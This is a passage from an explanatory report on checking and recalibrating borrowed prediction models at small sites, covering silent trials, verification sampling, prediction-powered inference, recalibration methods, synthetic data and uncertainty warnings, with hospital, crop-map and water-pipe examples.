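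Silent trials vary widely in quality. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what was wrong with the patients on site. There are no formal guidelines yet, but according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is drafting some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like to make silent trials mandatory.

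A silent trial is the operator's last chance to collect outcomes that the model has not influenced. It can't show that the model improves anything, since nobody acts on its output. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that showing improvement takes a different kind of study, ideally one that randomises who gets the intervention.

### Checking a random sample

The hospital at least learns about readmissions to its own wards, but the crop programme can check its map only by sending someone to the fields, so it has to decide how many to visit.

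Suppose staff visit n randomly chosen fields that the map labels as maize, and find maize in all of them. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

This upper limit is 4.9% with 60 fields and 1.0% with 300. A perfect score on 60 checks therefore doesn't rule out that nearly one maize label in 20 is wrong, and a single error among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. The calculation holds only if the fields are a random sample. Sixty fields beside the main road may all belong to better-off farmers, and checking them would reveal little about the other farmers' fields.

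Operators usually check only the cases that the model flagged, because those are the ones they act on. This causes verification bias. In the earlier example, the utility inspected the 50 pipes that its model flagged and found 20 leaks, but learned nothing about the other 950. Suppose it now inspects 95 of those, chosen at random, and finds 3 leaks. Each of the 95 pipes represents ten, so the 3 leaks stand for about 30. The estimated total is therefore about 50 leaks, of which the model flagged about 40%. Pooling the inspected pipes without this weighting would give 20 flagged leaks out of 23, overstating the model's sensitivity at 87%.

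The general method is to inspect each case i with a known probability πᵢ and divide by that probability when adding up:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the inspected cases,

where yᵢ is 1 if the case had the outcome and 0 if not. The flagged pipes have πᵢ = 1 and the others πᵢ = 0.1. The estimate is right on average as long as every pipe has some chance of inspection. If the crew never visits pipes under the railway, no weighting can make up for it.

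With only three leaks found, the 95% interval for the unflagged pipes runs from about 6 to 85 leaks, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 19% to 76%. The utility can make the estimate more precise by inspecting more of the pipes ranked just below the cut-off, where most of the missed leaks are likely to be, and fewer of the rest. It might inspect 30% of the next 100 pipes on the list and 8% of the remaining 850, which is 98 inspections. The drawback is that each leak found among those 850 pipes then counts as 12.5 leaks in the estimate. If a regulator already requires a set number of inspections each year, the utility can choose some of those at random and pay almost nothing extra.

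The same applies to hospitals. If a hospital gives a thorough work-up only to patients with a high sepsis score, it will find sepsis mainly in those patients, and the model will seem to miss very few cases.

### Estimates with few labels or none

Because checking is expensive, statisticians have looked for ways to estimate a model's performance from its inputs and outputs, using few or no recorded outcomes (labels).

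The simplest method estimates accuracy from the model's average confidence, which equals its accuracy if the model is well calibrated. This would have worked for the crop classifier on in-season images of Kearney, Nebraska, but on off-season images of the same place it would have estimated about twice the true accuracy. More refined versions first learn from the source operator's data how confidence relates to accuracy, but they also fail when that relation changes, and a local test should detect that change.

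Importance weighting starts from the source operator's test results and adjusts them to the local mix of cases. Each source case gets the weight

w(x) = P_local(x) / P_source(x),

so that cases common locally count for more. Suppose the crop map mislabelled 10% of large fields and 30% of small ones in its home region, where 80% of fields were large. Its overall error rate there was 14%. If only 10% of the smallholders' fields are large, the weights are 1/8 for large fields and 4.5 for small ones, and the expected error rate is 28%. This needs no field visits, and a vendor can supply the necessary figures in one small table. But it assumes that a small field is as hard to classify in the new region as in the old one. In other words, it corrects for covariate shift and ignores relationship shift. It also fails if some local cases, such as fields with two crops, never occurred in the source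 data, because no weight can create them.

Every method that uses no local outcomes has this limit. Patients in the two towns had identical records but readmission rates of 8% and 25%, so any such method would give both towns the same estimate and be wrong by at least 8.5 percentage points in one of them.

A few local outcomes make a better estimate possible. Prediction-powered inference uses a small labelled sample to correct the model's predictions on many unlabelled cases. For an average, such as the share of fields with maize, the estimate is

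(1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where f is the model, the first sum covers N unlabelled cases and the second covers n labelled ones. The first part is what the model predicts overall, and the second is its average error where someone has checked.

Suppose the map labels 40% of the programme's 10,000 fields as maize, and staff visit 100 fields at random. The map labels 42 of these as maize, but 14 of those hold another crop, and it misses 2 maize fields, so the true number is 30. The map therefore overstates the maize share in the sample by 12 percentage points, and subtracting this from 40% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. The visits alone would have given 30%, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The combined estimate has a standard error of 3.8 points, about the same as from 140 visits without the map.

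The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the second part removes the model's bias. But a bad model makes the estimate less precise. If the model's errors vary more than the outcomes do, the operator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. A refined version called PPI++ therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a weight that shrinks towards zero when the predictions don't help.

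A borrowed model is likely to be bad in this way. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) first use the same labelled cases to adapt the model. Fitting and testing the correction on the same cases would bias the result, because a model looks too accurate on cases it has learned from. So they split the labelled cases into groups, fit a correction to the model on all groups but one, measure the corrected model's error on the group left out, and repeat until every group has been left out once. Two weights set how much the original predictions and the correction contribute. If both are zero, the result depends only on the labelled cases.

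The researchers tested this on models used in a later year or a new place. The table shows the average squared error as a fraction of the error from using the labelled cases alone, so lower is better.

| Quantity estimated | Labels | PPI++ | Transfer-calibrated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals, later year | 100 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Wealth in ten new countries, from satellite images | 200 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
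| Income, later year | 200 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Share of tissue images with tumour, two new hospitals | 100 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Error rate of speech recognition, Yoruba accents | 500 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The hospital result is the most relevant here. The tumour model's accuracy fell from 97% at home to 79% and 67% at the new hospitals, and it estimated that 34% of images contained tumour when 50% did. Even so, 100 labelled images together with the adapted model were as useful as about 139 labelled images alone, so the hospital would still need to label images, but fewer of them. The bicycle model's predictions were too low but rose and fell with the real rentals, and 100 labels used with that model were as useful as about 700 alone.

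Vadlamani and colleagues prove that, with the best weights, their method is never less precise than using the labelled cases alone, but the proof applies as the number of labels grows large. The examples in the table all had at least 100 labels. In another test, which estimated 19 quantities at once, every method that used predictions had problems with fewer than 500 labels. Nominal 95% intervals for the tumour and wealth estimates contained the true value between 88% and 99% of the time, so some were too narrow. The guarantee is therefore untested for an operator with only 15 outcomes. The method also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of local cases. If staff label only the flagged cases, the correction will be wrong for all the others.

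### Deciding with incomplete evidence

Some operators will never have enough outcomes for a narrow interval, but they may not need one. An operator choosing between using the model, acting on everybody and acting on nobody only has to know which is best.

*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) measures uncertainty by the expected loss in net benefit it causes. Suppose the rural hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the score's net benefit is 0.03 and a 30% chance that it is −0.01, which is slightly harmful. Using the score has an expected net benefit of 0.018. If the hospital could learn the truth first, it would use the score only in the good case, for an expected net benefit of 0.021. The difference, 0.003, is the expected value of perfect information. With 250 patients a year, that is worth less than one readmitted patient reached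 per year, so a long study would hardly be worthwhile. If the hospital instead thought net benefits of 0.03 and −0.03 were equally likely, perfect information would be worth 0.015, or almost four patients a year.

In *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) extend this to studies of a given size. They calculate how much of the value of perfect information a study with n cases is expected to capture, or how likely the study is to identify the best option. In their example, also a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, meeting these criteria required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. They also show how to multiply the benefit of better decisions by the number of decisions the operator will make, then subtract the cost of collecting cases. A small operator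 makes few decisions, so by this calculation it should also run smaller studies.

The starting belief is the weak point, because a hospital that takes its 70% from the vendor's accuracy figures will conclude that testing is hardly worthwhile and will miss any hidden failure. A more realistic starting point is how widely the model's results have varied between other sites. A hospital that began with the wide range of published results for Epic's first sepsis model would find a local test well worth its cost.

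The hospital can also choose something between full adoption and rejection. Poursoltan and colleagues list several options after a silent trial, including correcting the probabilities, changing the threshold, limiting the model to certain patients, testing further and postponing the launch. If the hospital finds that the score ranks patients better than ranking them by past admissions, but predicts 50% more readmissions than occur, it can have the nurse call the 150 patients with the highest scores and leave the predicted probabilities out of its staffing plan.

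## Correcting the probabilities with little local data

If a readmission score ranks a hospital's patients well but predicts 50% more readmissions than occur, the hospital can recalibrate it by adjusting the probabilities to local outcomes, without retraining the model. It can then use the probabilities in its staffing plan. For example, if the score predicted about 112 readmissions among 500 patients and only 75 were readmitted, multiplying every patient's odds by roughly 0.6 corrects the total. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes about 13%.

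The four usual corrections need increasing amounts of local data.

| Correction | Local data needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence adjustment | The local outcome rate, from any reliable source | Cases with the outcome look the same at both sites, and so do cases without it |
| Intercept only | Predictions and outcomes for local cases | The odds are wrong by the same factor for every case |
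| Intercept and slope (Platt scaling) | The same, with more outcomes | The true log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | The same, with far more outcomes | True risk never falls as predicted risk rises |

None of these methods improves the ranking. Each one replaces the model's prediction with a number that depends only on that prediction, and normally keeps the cases in the same order. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that this is why the third method leaves discrimination unchanged. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring cases the same risk, and a negative fitted slope would reverse the order. A negative slope means that the model ranked the local cases worse than chance, so the model isn't worth correcting.

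Recalibration therefore matters only to an operator that uses a threshold or plans for a total.

### Adjusting for prevalence

The simplest correction comes from Bayes' rule. The odds of the outcome for a case with inputs x are the odds before anyone looks at the inputs, multiplied by the likelihood ratio L(x) = P(x | outcome) / P(x | no outcome). On the log-odds scale, the model's prediction is

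logit(p_model) = logit(π_train) + ln L(x),

where π_train is the outcome rate in the training data. Under prevalence shift, L(x) is the same at the new site and only the starting odds differ:

logit(p_local) = logit(π_local) + ln L(x).

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes L(x), which nobody needs to know:

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local).

Suppose 10% of patients in the training data had the outcome, the local rate is 3%, and the model gives a local patient a 20% risk. The predicted odds are 0.25 and the training odds are 0.111, so this patient's inputs multiply the odds by 2.25. Multiplying the local odds of 0.031 by 2.25 gives odds of 0.070, or a risk of about 6.5%.

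Both rates are easy to get wrong. π_train has to be the rate the model effectively learned from, which may not be the rate at the source operator. Laven's pipe models gave breaks and non-breaks equal total weight in training, so their π_train is 50%, although only about 3.5% of pipes broke. At a utility with that same break rate, entering 50% for π_train corrects a raw probability of 50% to 3.5%, while entering 3.5% for both rates would leave it at 50%. π_local has to follow the vendor's definition of the outcome. If that definition includes readmissions to other hospitals, a hospital that doesn't hear about them will enter too low a figure.

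Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested the formula on their antibiotic models. They trained the models on three of their four hospitals, applied them to the fourth, and entered the fourth hospital's resistance rate into the formula. In five of the 20 combinations of model and hospital, the resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The adjustment reduced the mean expected calibration error in those five from 0.061 to 0.037, and four of them improved. Across all 20, the mean error fell from 0.044 to 0.033, and 15 improved.

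That is a useful gain from one number, but more than half of the error remained in the five cases where the formula had most to correct. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers supplied the true resistance rate of the cases they were predicting, while a real hospital would have last year's rate. In a further experiment, they resampled the cases to create larger gaps, and at a local resistance rate of 40% the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. The resampling did not change the scores of resistant and susceptible cases, so the formula's assumption was guaranteed to hold. The experiment therefore shows how much the formula can correct when only prevalence differs.

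Populations seldom differ only in prevalence. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) examine what must be true of a disease's causes for the formula to hold. In their invented example, based on a gene variant and Alzheimer's disease, 10.9% of people in the source population get the disease. The figure is 17.6% in the target population because the variant and the other causes are all more common there.

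| | Risk with the variant | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source population | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Target population, true risk | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Target population, prevalence formula | 42.9% | 7.6% |

The formula is much closer to the truth than the unadjusted risks, though it overshoots for carriers. If only the variant had become more common (covariate shift), the original risks would have been right and any adjustment would have made them worse. The researchers found no simple pattern of variation in the causes that would make the formula exactly right for a marker of future disease. In their simulations, the formula still lost less information than leaving the risks unadjusted when the causes tended to rise and fall together, which they think is common.

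### Fitting the intercept

An operator with some local outcomes can estimate the correction instead of deducing it. The operator fits the calibration intercept to those outcomes and adds it to the log-odds of every prediction. This is right under prevalence shift, and also when the same kinds of case do worse locally, as long as their odds are all worse by the same factor. The operator doesn't have to know which of the two has happened.

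*Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) shows that a common-sense shortcut corrects predictions too little. The shortcut divides the odds of the average observed risk by the odds of the average predicted risk, then multiplies every prediction's odds by the result. Suppose half the patients have a true risk of 10% and half 50%, and the model predicts 14.3% and 60%. Multiplying the odds by 0.667 gives the true risk in both groups, but the shortcut multiplies them by 0.725 because it compares the averages, 30% and 37.1%.

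The gap grows with the spread of the predictions, so it is largest for good models. For 571 patients with chronic lung disease, the paper found a correct factor of 0.358 for flare-ups and a shortcut factor of 0.403. In the earlier example of 1,000 pipes, where the model expected 100 breaks and 30 occurred, the shortcut would predict about 35. An operator that has the individual predictions should fit the intercept instead of using the shortcut, which any statistics package can do. The paper also gives an approximate formula for operators that know only the mean and variance of the predictions.

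The intercept is about as uncertain as the O/E ratio because both depend on the same total number of outcomes. With 15 outcomes, the correct multiplier for the odds could easily be 1.7 times higher or lower than the fitted one.

### Adding a slope

An intercept can't repair predictions that are too extreme, or too flat, as the Leiden infection model's were in Genk. Platt scaling fits two numbers:

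logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_model).

With a at 0 and b at 0.5, for example, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%.

Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality*, tried this at 20 county hospitals in Kenya. One of the four models they used, from Malawi, predicts which children with pneumonia will die in hospital. Its slope in Kenya was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, but its intercept was 0.81, so the true odds of death were more than twice the predicted odds. They fitted the correction to 30,343 children admitted from 2014 to 2018, of whom 2,458 died, and tested it on 20,326 children admitted from 2019 to 2021.

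In the later group, the intercept was about 0.13 and the slope 1.08. Ogero and colleagues conclude that the corrected models were still not perfectly calibrated, and suggest combining several models instead. That seems harsh, because the correction reduced the error in the odds from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.14. The remaining error probably had little to do with sample size. Even a correction based on thousands of deaths may not fit later patients, and between the two periods the share of children with severe lack of oxygen rose from 13% to 24% and mortality rose from 8.1% to 9.6%.

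### What flexibility costs

Isotonic regression sorts local cases by predicted risk and fits a step function that never decreases, instead of a straight line. Each step is set to the observed frequency of the outcome among its cases. This can correct any bend in the relation between predicted and true risk, but with few outcomes the steps mostly reflect chance. Every case ranked below the lowest-ranked case that had the outcome gets a risk of exactly zero.

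Ebrahim's simulations show how this freedom can add error. When a tabular foundation model learned from 500 patients, 10% of whom had the outcome, its probabilities were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. After Platt scaling on another 100 patients, about 10 of whom had the outcome, they were off by 3.5 points. For models built on 500 patients, every correction fitted to 100 patients made the probabilities worse. With 500 patients for the correction, the intercept and Platt methods did no harm and sometimes helped a little. Isotonic regression was the worst choice with either 100 or 500 patients. When the original model learned from 3,000 patients, even Platt scaling on 500 patients usually added error, up to 1.1 points.

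These simulated patients came from the population the model was built for, so there was little to correct and noise outweighed any benefit. Borrowed models are often much further off. In Ebrahim's two real datasets where the outcome rate changed, Platt scaling on 500 local patients reduced the average error from 20–22 points to about 2 for stroke and from 12–14 to about 3 for sepsis. Correcting with 100 patients helped less.

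Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients for Platt scaling, but the number of bad outcomes is more informative than the number of patients. At the outcome rates in those datasets, 500 patients include about 275 bad outcomes after stroke or 95 in sepsis, but at a rate of 3% they would include only 15.

### Two rural hospitals in Tennessee

Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, provide the most direct evidence about small hospitals. They studied a network in Middle Tennessee with one urban academic centre and two hospitals in mostly rural communities. All three use LACE+, an extended version of the LACE index. The researchers compared its predictions from August 2021 to December 2024 with unplanned readmissions within 30 days. (LACE+ predicts readmission or death, so counting only readmissions would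 by itself make its risks look a little too high.)

| Hospital | Cases required | Cases available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | 14,244 | 42,303 | 0.63 |
| First rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 | 0.68 |
| Second rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 | 0.56 |

The number of available cases is the average for one year of calibration data. At their 2024 volumes, one rural hospital would need about three and a half years to collect the required number of cases, and the other almost ten.

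Brown and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on one year's records and tested it on the next year's, and did this three times. A correction based on the main hospital's records left predictions worse calibrated at both rural hospitals than at the main one. Corrections based on each rural hospital's own records came closer to ideal calibration, but the results varied more from year to year. Combining all three hospitals' records gave the correction enough data, but the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the records, so the results hardly differed from using its records alone.

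Local correction can still help when there is less data than required. The required numbers come from formulas for measuring a model's performance precisely, and a rough correction can be better than none if the original error is large. At the second rural hospital, though, the AUROC of 0.56 is a bigger problem than the shortage of data. Even the best possible correction there would give most patients a probability close to the local average.

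### Copied and synthetic records

The researchers also tried to reach the required numbers by resampling, or drawing repeatedly from the same local records. This worked well enough at the first rural hospital but not at the second, where they suspect the correction overfitted.

Resampling can't add information about the hospital's patients. Platt scaling chooses the a and b that maximise the log-likelihood, Σ ℓᵢ(a, b), where ℓᵢ measures how well the corrected prediction fits case i. If every case appears k times, the sum becomes k × Σ ℓᵢ(a, b), which is largest at the same a and b. Random resampling adds a little noise, because it copies some cases more often than others. Turning 905 records into 15,299 makes the standard errors look about four times smaller than they really are.

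A generator model learns the patterns in real patient records and produces synthetic records of invented patients who resemble the real ones. If it learns from several hospitals and then imitates patients from the smallest, it can bring in outside information, which makes it an indirect form of partial pooling. A generator trained only on the smallest hospital's own records can add nothing to them except its built-in assumptions.

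Brown and colleagues tested this on records from intensive care units across the United States. They grouped hospitals by region and size, and trained a model to predict death in intensive care on the group of largest hospitals in each region. They then corrected the model for the three smaller groups, which they call sites, fitting the corrections to patients from 2014 and testing them on patients from 2015. The table gives the distance from ideal calibration, √(a² + (b − 1)²), where a is the intercept and b the slope of the calibration line. Lower values are better. The last column shows the best of three generators that learned from all sites.

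| Site | Main-site correction | Combined | Own records | Own records, resampled | Best synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, smallest | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Northeast, first | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Northeast, second | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Northeast, third | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The paper argues that synthetic data can help small hospitals recalibrate, but these results give little support for that. At the Southern site, the best synthetic data halved the error from using local records alone, but the main site's correction and the combined correction both reduced it further, and neither needs a generator. At the first two Northeastern sites, local records alone worked best, even though each site had roughly half the required number of patients or fewer. The strongest support comes from the third Northeastern site, where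 a mix of synthetic and resampled records worked best.

The last column also makes synthetic data look better than it would in practice, because a hospital wouldn't know in advance which generator to pick. The generator that did best at the Southern site had errors of 0.65 and 0.76 at the first two Northeastern sites. At the third, the worst generator had an error of 2.40, compared with 0.98 for the main site's correction.

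In a second version of the experiment, the researchers drew individual hospitals at random, each with at least 500 patients. Among the same methods, synthetic data did best at three of the six smaller sites and local records did best at the other three. Where synthetic data did best, its lead was narrow and the intervals overlapped. At one of the sites where local records did best, the gap was large (0.32, compared with 0.74 for the best generator).

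The size of the original error seems to explain most of the pattern. In the Northeast, the main site's correction was badly off, so even a noisy local correction improved on it. At the smallest Southern site, the main site's correction was nearly right, so a local one could improve the probabilities only slightly but could make them much worse. That site's patients may also have changed, since their number rose from 3,242 in 2014 to 5,840 in 2015.

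### Why measurements need fewer cases

Models that predict a measurement instead of a yes-or-no outcome need far less local data. *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression* (Sharma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of how thick each region of the brain's cortex should be in a healthy person of a given age and sex. The team trained it on 21,351 people at 216 sites and moved it to six other sites, where differences in scanners and procedures shift the measurements.

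Before any correction, the model overestimated thickness at all six new sites, by between 0.19 and 0.89 standard deviations on average. The spread it predicted was already about right. The researchers then refitted four numbers that set the average, spread and shape of the predicted distribution, and left the rest of the model unchanged. With data from about 20 healthy local people, the fit improved at five of the six sites, and the average error was at most 0.34 standard deviations at all six. With 100 people, the average error was at most 0.19. With only five people, the correction was unstable and could be worse than no correction.

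The simplest correction was again the best for small samples. With 20 people, adjusting only the average improved the researchers' measure of fit by a median of 6.0%, compared with 3.6% for adjusting all four numbers. With about 50 people, adjusting all four did equally well.

Twenty people are enough when the model predicts a measurement, because each measurement shows how far off the prediction was. The standard error of an average of n independent measurements is the standard deviation divided by √n, or 0.22 standard deviations for 20 people. But 20 patients who each have a 5% chance of an outcome will have one outcome on average, which is almost no help in telling whether the true rate is 3% or 8%.

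The same arithmetic could help the smallholder programme if it wanted to predict yields. Adjei's Rwandan maize fields had a standard deviation of 1,874 kg per hectare, so harvesting 20 randomly chosen fields would give the national average with a standard error of about 420 kg. Assuming the other countries' average gave an error of about 1,500 kg. Twenty fields would remove most of that error, though they wouldn't help distinguish good fields from bad ones. The measurements have to be independent and representative. Sharma and colleagues chose healthy people across the site's age range. Twenty consecutive readings from one flow meter would give much less information than measurements from 20 people.

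### Choosing a correction by the number of outcomes

Studies of models that operators update over time also favour simple corrections. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting the whole model never beat recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. Ma, Jia and Zhang, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found that correcting the intercept was more reliable than a full refit when current outcomes were few and the slope was stable. Correcting a model that doesn't need it can make its calibration worse. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updated models were less well calibrated than the model left unchanged.

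An operator can limit this cost by shrinking the correction towards no change. Let O be the number of outcomes observed and E the number the model expected. The shrunken ratio is

r = (O + k) / (E + k),

and the operator chooses the intercept so that the corrected predictions add up to r × E. The constant k acts as k extra outcomes that occurred exactly as predicted, much as the other utilities' experience acted as extra kilometre-years in the partial pooling of break rates. Under the same kind of assumptions, the right k is 1 divided by the variance of the true O/E ratio between sites. If the ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, k is 4. If it varies by only 0.25, k is 16.

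| Observed (O) | Expected (E) | O / E | Shrunken ratio, k = 4 | Shrunken ratio, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 24 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 75 | 112 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Published tests of the model at other sites are the best guide to k. The results for borrowed hospital models vary so much that a k of about 4 is probably a better default than 16. When several small sites share a model, they can estimate the amount of shrinkage together. *When Average Calibration Fails* (2026) does this for the cut-offs of a model that outlines tumours on scans. One hospital had only six cases, and a cut-off based on those alone would have marked almost the whole scan as tumour. For another hospital, which had 23 cases, shrinkage towards the pooled result gave a practical cut-off.

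*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that in small samples, shrinkage improves the calibration slope on average but makes it more variable, because the amount of shrinkage is uncertain. The warning applies to shrinkage estimated from the same small sample, which is a good reason to set k in advance from other sites' results.

The following rule combines these results with the standard errors. The cut-offs are approximate, and no study has tested them as a set.

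| Local outcomes | Correction |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Prevalence adjustment if a reliable local rate exists and prevalence shift is plausible, otherwise none |
| 10 to 100 | Intercept only, shrunk towards no change |
| 100 to 1,000 | Intercept and slope, with the slope shrunk towards 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Intercept and slope, or isotonic regression if the calibration curve clearly bends |

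An operator can move down a row early if the error is very large, as it was in Ebrahim's stroke data. It should stay a row higher if the model already performs well on similar cases nearby. It should also be slow to conclude that any correction has worked. In Ebrahim's simulations, when a first test found miscalibration and a second test, run after Platt scaling, found none, the probabilities were adequate only about half the time.

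The rural hospital, with 75 readmissions in two years, should correct the intercept and keep the original slope. Shrinkage changes its corrected total only slightly, from 75 to 76. A site with 15 outcomes where the model predicted 24 should aim for a corrected total of about 16. Both should store the original predictions with the corrected ones so they can compare both sets with next year's outcomes, which will provide the first fair test of whether the correction helped.

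## Making the model signal unfamiliar cases

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities on average, but it doesn't help with a patient who resembles nobody in the source operator's records, because the software still returns a plausible number. Some software tries to detect such cases and either shows a warning beside the prediction or abstains, meaning it withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person or a fallback rule.

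### What a warning can mean

Users can't easily act on a warning unless they know what triggered it. Suppose a readmission model was trained on people over 65. A 19-year-old is unlike anyone in the training data, but may be an easy case because he will almost certainly stay well. A 70-year-old with a predicted risk of 50% may resemble thousands of source patients and still be a hard case, because half of those patients were readmitted. In the town with the district nurse, every patient looks familiar, but the score is too high for nearly all of them because the whole site differs from where the model was trained.

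| Meaning | Can the inputs reveal it? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The case is unlike the training data | Yes, if the difference lies in a recorded input | Check the entry for errors, then rely on local judgement |
| The case is hard | Through the model's probability, if that probability holds locally | Gather more information about the case |
| The site has a different mix of cases | Yes, from many cases together | Repeat the input checks and test locally |
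| The same inputs lead to different outcomes at the site | No | Follow up local outcomes |

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the most popular detectors measure whether a model is uncertain about its answer, or whether its internal summary of a case is unusual. Neither measure establishes whether the case came from a different population. For example, training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes animals from aeroplanes, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat.

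### The model's own confidence

The easiest signal to use is the model's confidence in its most likely answer. The software flags every case below some cut-off, such as 80%. This finds hard cases, as long as the probabilities are right, but it is a poor way to find unfamiliar ones because many models become more confident as the inputs become more extreme. The pipe model in the unit example, logit(p) = −2 − 0.006 × d, gives a 6-inch (152.4 mm) main a 5.1% risk of breaking, so its confidence that the main will hold is about 95%. For a tunnel 2,000 mm wide, which resembles nothing in the city's register, the predicted risk is 0.00008%, so its confidence that the tunnel will hold is almost 100%.

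Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, found the same behaviour in models that predict deaths in intensive care. They multiplied one randomly chosen input by between 10 and 10,000, much as a unit error would, and checked whether the models' uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the originals. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random corrupted record gets a higher uncertainty score than a random original. For most of the models, AUROC fell below 0.5 as the corruption grew, meaning that badly corrupted records tended to get lower uncertainty scores than the originals.

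A year earlier, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues had shown in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that good calibration on source data doesn't carry over to shifted data. They tested image classifiers on 80 combinations of distortion and severity. Temperature scaling, a relative of Platt scaling that divides the model's raw scores by a single number, gave good probabilities on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong distortion.

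Much larger models have the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, eight of them trained on satellite or aerial images. An encoder turns an image into an embedding, from which a small classifier predicts the label. The study added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest, and almost every model became overconfident. Temperature scaling on clean images did not reduce the satellite-trained encoders' average expected calibration error under moderate cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

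Encoders trained on everyday photographs had an average error of 0.241 and were less overconfident than those trained on satellite images. The researchers suggest that training on satellite images makes an encoder's output change less when image quality drops, so the classifier's confidence falls little. Their evidence is a correlation, and one satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, contradicts it.

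Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when the software dropped the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. The gain shrank to about zero under heavy corruption, partly because low accuracy limits the possible improvement. If only 15% of predictions are right, dropping the ideal 10% raises accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with about nine points on clean images. But a second measure, which compares the full confidence ranking with a perfect one, also became about five times worse under cloud, so confidence did become less informative.

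The corruptions were synthetic, and a separate cloud check would catch that problem. But confidence has also failed as a warning on real images. When Kolluru and colleagues tested a crop classifier on images from the wrong months, its accuracy fell but it kept most of its confidence.

### Agreement among several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. The software averages their predictions and measures how much they disagree. The test of the crop classifier used Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by running one network repeatedly and switching off random parts of it each time.

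Disagreement between models can, in principle, separate hard cases from unfamiliar ones. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, which is 1 at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. Suppose four models score two patients.

| Patient | Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
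| Hard case | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar case | 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The averages are identical. The difference in the last column, called mutual information, is high only when the models' predictions conflict, which tends to happen where the training data are consistent with several answers.

In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles stayed the most accurate and best calibrated under strong distortion, and most of the benefit came from the first five models. Ensembles were the standard recommendation for some years as a result. But all the members learn from the same records, so they can make the same prediction even for cases unlike any in those records. Ulmer and colleagues explain that each network divides the space of possible patients into regions that extend without limit. Averaging several networks widens the uncertain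 strip along the borders between regions, but the ensemble still makes confident predictions across most of the space where there are no records.

Random forests, which several of the pipe studies used, have a version of this problem. No tree can split on an age above that of the oldest pipe in the training data, so every tree treats a 300-year-old pipe as if it were that oldest pipe's age, and the trees' predictions agree. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) shows that a forest's prediction intervals stay the same width however far a case lies outside the training data.

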